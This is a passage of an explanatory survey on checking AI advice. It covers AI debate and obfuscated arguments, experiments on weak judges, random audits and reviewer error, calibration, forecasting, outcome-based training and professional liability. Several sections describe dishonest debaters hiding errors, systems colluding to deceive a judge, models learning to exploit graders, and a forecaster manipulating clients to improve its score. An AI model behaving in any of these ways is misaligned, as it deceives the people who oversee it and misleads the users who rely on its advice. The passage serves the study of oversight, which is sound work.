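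The paper also proves that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly. Go with a move limit illustrates this. If Alice says that the first player can force a win and Bob denies it, they can play the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. If Alice is right, she has a winning reply to everything Bob does. Every question in PSPACE has an equivalent game of this kind. Working alone, the same judge could settle only questions in P, or those in NP if given a written witness. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the question depends on a black box.

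Suppose an AI system says that no clause in a contract of 1,000 clauses allows early termination. A judge working alone would have to read them all. In a debate, the opponent can point to clause 734, which lets the customer leave on 60 days' notice, and the judge only has to read that clause. If the claim is true, the opponent can still name a clause, but the judge will see that it doesn't allow early termination. The opponent's failure to find a clause is good evidence for the claim only if the opponent reads carefully and tries to win. The right to leave could also come from two clauses read together, or from a statute outside the contract, and then reading one clause would not be enough.

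A disputed total takes longer to settle because no single entry obviously disproves it. Suppose the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to 84,510, but Alice claims the total is 84,600.

1. Alice states a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to 84,600.
2. At least one of these totals must be wrong. Bob, who has added up the ledger himself, points to a wrong one.
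3. Alice splits that half in two and states a total for each part, and Bob again points to a wrong one.
4. After ten halvings, one entry is left. Alice claims that it is 450, and the judge opens the ledger and finds 360.

The judge has done ten additions and read one entry. If Alice's original total had been right, she could have stated true totals throughout, and Bob would have had nothing false to point to. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

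Alice could also write out every step of her calculation at the start and let Bob point to a mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge then has to read. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the step Bob disputes and three for its two inputs and its result.

### Errors that neither debater can find

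Bob won the ledger debate because he knew which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that human debaters could often construct false arguments in which nobody knew where the mistake was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the opponent has to guess every time.

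Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. Honest and dishonest arguments looked alike in these debates because both were long and a mistake in any step could ruin them. To defend a wrong answer, a dishonest debater picks a plausible supporting claim that is about as likely to be false as true, then defends that claim in the same way. After several rounds, some of the claims are probably false, but neither debater knows which.

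If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes.

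Professional knowledge often meets neither condition. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% sure that a child is seriously ill, but unable to break that judgement into steps a parent could check. Barnes and Christiano think such cases are much more common than those in which an expert can write out the full argument.

### Two replies and what they assume

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob accepts it or points to one step, and people judge only that step. The researchers proved that the honest debater needs little more computing power than working through the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument's length, so a person might read a few sentences of a long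 contract instead of all of it.

People can judge the same evidence differently, so the method also lets a debater predict what share of people will reach a given judgment. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, several people look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

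The guarantee has demanding assumptions. Alice must be able to produce the complete argument, and both debaters must predict human judgements accurately. The theorem also takes those judgements as the standard of truth, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most people share. Finally, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small changes in the judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most K · δ, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

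The first assumption can fail. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long to write out, even if the AI system's calculation was short. The debaters then have to split the argument up and explore only part of it, which brings back the original problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one a person can judge. Alice earns points for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities.

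Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides a mistake the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice therefore can't benefit from hiding the false claim, even though Bob never finds it.

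The theorem guarantees that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win only if the AI system can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

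For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. The paper shows that ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. If someone must meet ten conditions to qualify for a benefit, ρ is 10, and a 5% chance of error on each condition could make the conclusion wrong up to half the time. Many legal answers likewise depend on meeting every one of several conditions. The protocol favours soundness over completeness, because it rejects a true claim if every available argument for it is too unstable. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

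Debate also requires two systems of similar ability that oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. They show that the judge can check a sample of the human judgements instead of relying on an opponent, provided the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. No such method works for every question, since some conclusions depend on every judgement being right.

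### When the judge can't see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the text. In the consultancy condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

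| Judge | Without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the story scored about 89% on similar questions, so the debate almost made up for the judges not having the story. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

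*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Even then, a judge who could read the text did better. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from the debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from better reasoning about them.

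Debate can still be useful to someone with a contract of 1,000 clauses or a thick medical file, who is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. But a typical chatbot user hears only one adviser, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. When Kenton and colleagues let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, judges were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. In debates, judges were much better at recognising a wrong choice.

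### When the judge sees everything

Later experiments give the judge the same information as the debaters, so any gain has to come from better reasoning or knowledge. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only the solver, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two combinations.

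Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single good critique may be enough. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it is based on only five combinations.

Debate can fail to help a weaker judge on expert-level questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied cases where two AI advisers disagreed and at least one was right. After an ordinary debate, weaker model judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. When the advisers could change their minds and had to identify the exact point in dispute, accuracy rose to 62.1%. But if the advisers agree, the judge nearly always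 accepts their answer, so the result depends mostly on the advisers. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while in the group with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could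 be due to chance.

The closest evidence in medicine concerns factual claims about COVID-19. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. The judges assessed general claims and did not have to decide what a particular patient should do.

But people don't always reward the better argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges often sided with a debater whose case exploited a common reasoning error. Only eight judges based their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, and two of them chose the debater who exploited the error, compared with 119 of the other 188. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI systems less of an advantage than it gave people.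 It suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

All these experiments test debates between existing models, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit a model grader's mistakes less than models trained in the ordinary way. They also cite a study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

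### "Should I settle?"

Suppose someone suing a former employer gets a settlement offer of 40,000. A trial would cost her 15,000 win or lose, and she would receive 100,000 if she won and nothing if she lost. On average, a trial pays more than settling only if her chance of winning is above 55%, since 0.55 · 100,000 − 15,000 = 40,000.

A debate could settle some of this. One debater might find a statute that caps damages at 50,000. Even a certain win would then leave her with only 35,000, so the offer would be better. The judge can read the statute, and her lawyer can confirm that it applies. A debate could also expose a missed deadline, or a clause in the offer that makes her give up her pension rights.

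If there is no such fact, the debaters may be left arguing over whether her chance of winning is 50% or 60%. The answer may depend on which witnesses the jury believes, or on how the court interprets a word like "reasonable". Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. A trial would reveal who wins, but only after she had turned down the offer. Moving the estimate from just 54% to 56% would also reverse the conclusion.

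Whether a litigant should accept a settlement offer depends partly on her circumstances. If she would lose her home by losing at trial, she might sensibly accept the offer even with a 70% chance of winning. An honest debater would have to say that the right choice depends on how much risk she can bear. If the rules require the judge to choose between "settle" and "go to trial", that debater may be unable to beat an opponent who confidently recommends one of them.

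Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their example, a debate about where to go on holiday, by assuming that the judge can rank any two destinations. The equivalent here is to let the client decide how much risk to take and limit the debate to fact and law. Jiang and colleagues' procedure may suit her better than an ordinary debate, because it can end by identifying the exact point in dispute. She could then ask another lawyer whether her chance of winning is above 55%, instead of asking whether to settle.

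## Random audits, later outcomes and liability

Nobody can prove to a litigant that settling is the right choice, but it is possible to check how often her adviser's answers turn out to be right. For many requests without a witness, such a track record is the best evidence available, though it gives only a probability that the next answer is right.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose an expert checks 59 randomly chosen answers from a chatbot and finds them all correct. If the chatbot were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of all 59 being correct would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The expert can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. In general, ruling out an error rate of p or more at this confidence takes n randomly chosen answers, all correct, with (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is about 3/p when p is small.

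| Error rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

One mistake in the sample makes it weaker evidence. The expert would then need 93 answers, with no second mistake, to rule out 5%.

The result applies only to the pool the sample came from. If questions about deadlines make up 5% of the chatbot's answers, a sample of 59 contains about three of them, far too few to judge how it handles deadlines. The result also applies only to the system as it was during the audit, because a model can get better or worse without a change of name or version, as the test on the invented spacecraft statute showed.

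### When the reviewer misses errors

If the expert catches only a third of the errors, 59 answers in which the expert finds no errors rule out an error rate of about 15% instead of 5%, and ruling out 5% takes 179 such answers. Catching only a third is realistic. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts with errors.

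False alarms make an audit overstate the error rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 5% of correct ones. If she flags 8% of the sample, the best estimate of the true error rate is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%.

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A larger sample won't reveal errors that a reviewer always misses. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the measured catch rate is too high.

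*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines this weakness in AI-written notes of medical consultations. An AI judge rated notes with a planted error and the same notes without it. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, the judge scored 0.89 at telling the two apart when the error was a false statement, but only 0.56 when it was an omission, even when told to look for omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, catching 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging 6% of the complete ones. Legal research is harder to check this way, because no transcript lists every precedent an answer should mention.

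People often do worse when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. It reports that wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate might lose its users' trust sooner.

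Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group chose the right diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the group with error-free recommendations. The gap averages over all six cases, so it was probably about twice as large on the three faulty ones.

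Reviewers do much better when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor reading such a note was in the room and remembers the conversation. In simulations, editing an AI-drafted note took 4.5 minutes on average. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they need more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an AI agent's programming work and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

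A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for doctors who use AI as a second opinion. If a doctor and a model each miss 10% of cases independently, they will both miss the same case only 1% of the time. If the same rare symptoms mislead them both, the second opinion won't catch the first one's mistakes.

### Spending a limited checking budget

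Checking an answer is worth the cost if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs 50 and finds 80% of errors. It is worth running on an answer about a mortgage that has a 2% chance of being wrong, with 10,000 at stake, because the expected saving is 0.02 · 0.8 · 10,000 = 160. It isn't worth running on an answer about a phone tariff that has a 10% chance of being wrong, with 100 at stake, because the expected saving is 0.1 · 0.8 · 100 = 8. Cao (2026) uses a similar condition in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* to explain why journals and online platforms stop inspecting work when its volume grows.

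The rule needs a good estimate of the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as reviewers of client briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached a client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an estimated 135 minutes of later work. An organisation that concentrates its checks on risky answers should therefore also check a random sample, because checking only risky answers can't show how often the others are wrong.

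*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026), published in September, automates the choice for questions about company reports. After a model has answered, a small program called a router picks one of three options:

1. Return the answer without a check.
2. Have the model look for obvious slips, such as a wrongly copied figure, and otherwise keep the answer.
3. Have the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer, do the arithmetic with a calculator, confirm that the figures appear in the report, and compare the two results.

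The router uses only information available before any check, including the length of the question, the number of time periods it covers, the size of the table, and the answer's formula, sources and stated confidence. It also uses mismatches, such as an answer in dollars to a question about a percentage.

To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on 6,251 questions with known answers. For each question, they counted as best the option with the highest score, which was its correctness (1 or 0) minus λ times its cost, where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the options cost 1, 1.5 and 4 units, including the first answer, and only the third gives the right result. It scores 1 − 4λ, while skipping the check scores −λ, so the third option is best if λ is below 1/3. A router trained with a lower λ therefore checks more often and spends more.

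On 1,147 new questions, the router balanced accuracy against the amount of text used better than any fixed policy, for all six models tested. It used less text than solving every question twice and came close to the same accuracy, sometimes matching or exceeding it, perhaps because a check can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Jenq and Shen plot these results as a curve for each model and don't give one overall saving. Accuracy rose most with the first increases in the amount of text used.

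The same model wrote and checked each answer, so even the check that used the most computation could miss a misunderstanding. The training also required thousands of questions with known answers, and nobody has such a list for questions like "Should I refinance?"

### Confidence and abstention

A system can also decline to answer and refer the user to a human expert. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user 1,000 and a consultation with an expert costs 50. The system should then answer only if it estimates that the chance of an error is below 5%.

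This works only if the system is calibrated, so that, for example, answers it gives with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law early in 2026 and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%.

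Accuracy was lowest on ten problems about changes to the law since 2018, at 50% for Meta AI, 60% for Perplexity and 70% for ChatGPT. The instructions to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict may have inflated the chatbots' confidence, though many users also ask for a definite answer.

A random audit can test the threshold by checking a sample of the answers above it. If 59 sampled answers are all correct, the error rate among answers above the threshold is probably below 5%. The audit should also report how many questions the system declined, because a system can avoid mistakes by declining to answer.

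### Scoring forecasts

Some advice includes a forecast that can later be checked against the outcome. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an adviser gives a tenant a 70% chance of winning a case, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the tenant wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if the tenant loses.

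An adviser who really believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.7 · 0.09 + 0.3 · 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more certain, she expects 0.7 · 0.01 + 0.3 · 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, someone who believes q and says r expects

(r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when r = q. A rule that makes honesty the only best strategy is called strictly proper. The plain difference, without squaring, isn't proper. The same adviser would expect 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

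Forecasts need more than calibration to be useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which separates calibration from resolution. In this example, resolution is how well the forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

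AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, though how far they have caught up is disputed. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters led an earlier round with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

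The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison extrapolates from their old results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters see the current market price on market questions, and that by August none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten it. An AI system could therefore score well on those questions by staying close to the price, but no market quotes a price for whether a particular tenant will win.

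### Training on real events

Outcomes can also serve as rewards in training. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions until it was at least as accurate as leading models. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), rewards from a proper scoring rule improved a larger model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Training on forecasts may help with other questions too, since *OpenForecaster* reports better calibration on science and general knowledge.

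Waiting weeks for each reward would make training very slow, so researchers use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data. The choice of questions matters, and *Curating the Future* found that training on unfiltered questions generated from the news made a model worse.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose extending this to reasoning in general:

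1. The model writes its reasoning as a series of claims, each with a probability.
2. A second model predicts how each claim will turn out, and the first gets a provisional reward immediately.
3. When real results arrive for some of the claims, a proper scoring rule settles them, and the second model retrains on the results.
4. If the second model's predictions drift too far from reality, the provisional rewards count for less and the trainers settle more claims.

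They tested the central idea by training a small model to write programs, using the results of real test runs as the outcomes. The table shows the average test score at the end of training, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the reward | Result on real tests |
|---|---|
| A grader trained once and never updated | 0.063 |
| The same grader, updated with an AI judge's opinions | 0.288 |
| The same grader, updated with real results for 10% of programs | 0.397 |
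| Real results for every program | 0.460 |

With the fixed grader, the model had reached 0.617 before over-optimisation ruined it. Updating the grader with a modest number of real results prevented most of the damage, and worked better than updating it with another model's judgements. But the table reports only one run of each method, and the planned warning signal, drift in the grader's predictions, did not track how badly the model was exploiting the grader. A program's test results also arrive within seconds, so the experiment can't show whether the method would work for legal, medical or financial advice.

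### Outcomes that can't judge the advice

A model that advises a 30-year-old on her pension will be long out of use by the time she retires. Even when results come sooner, it can take years to distinguish skill from luck, as it does with fund managers. And many results never reach the adviser, because clients rarely report back.

The outcomes we observe can be a biased sample. Suppose an adviser tells people not to sue when it judges their claims weak, and most of them follow the advice. The claims that reach court are then mostly ones the adviser judged strong, so we rarely learn whether the others would have won. A good record on the strong claims does not show that the adviser was right to discourage the rest.

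Advice can also change the event it predicts. If an adviser tells a tenant that he has a 90% chance of eviction, the tenant may borrow money, pay the arrears and keep his home. The adviser then gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, even though the warning worked. Forecasting "90% if you don't pay" avoids the penalty, but that forecast can be checked only for tenants who don't pay. Rewarding accurate forecasts could also encourage manipulation, since a system that predicts a client will settle can improve its score by persuading her to settle. Reddy M and Karmakar treat this as an unsolved safety problem.

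### Liability

Where nobody can prove an answer right, the law can still give the adviser a reason to be careful. Carelessness doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from carelessness.

Suppose a lawyer saves 600 by not checking a brief, and one unchecked brief in 20 cites an invented case. If the court or the opponent notices 80% of these, the chance of detection is 4%, and the penalty has to exceed 15,000 to make checking worthwhile. If the mistake is instead an overlooked precedent that others notice only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the penalty has to exceed 120,000. Liability therefore works best against errors that are easy to expose, and it works poorly against people who couldn't pay the penalty. Even when it works, it shows only that the adviser had a reason to check.

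American courts now place the duty to check on whoever signs a document. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a judge sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) traces the rules that followed. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance requires lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task, and permits less checking where earlier tests justify it. In 2025 New York's court system told judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. In March 2026 it adopted a model rule for court filings, which individual judges may apply. Under that rule, a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted text and made sure it contains no invented material.

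Cao argues that sanctions work because lawyers now check AI-written briefs to avoid the consequences of being caught. The number of decisions about invented citations has fallen recently, which fits this explanation, although the researcher who counts them mostly credits better AI tools. Checks by several people can still fail. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which invented citations got past both the filing lawyer and the trial judge. The judge relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

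Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that these rules demand careful review without evidence of how often each tool fails or how often reviewers catch its errors.

Malpractice law makes professionals answerable for their advice, whether or not they used AI. A client generally has to prove that the professional fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused a loss. Someone whose lawyer missed a deadline usually has to show that she would otherwise have won, an outcome nobody observed. Auditing standards set a more explicit limit by requiring "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor who sampled properly may therefore escape liability even if the accounts were false.

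The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that awareness alone won't be enough.

Someone who asks a chatbot directly has no professional to hold responsible, but may have a claim against the company that runs it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline's website stated the correct policy, so the error was easy to prove. People who use a chatbot to write their own court filings are in a weaker position. Where a New York judge has adopted the model rule, they have the same duty as a lawyer to review the text, although the chatbot may be their only help.
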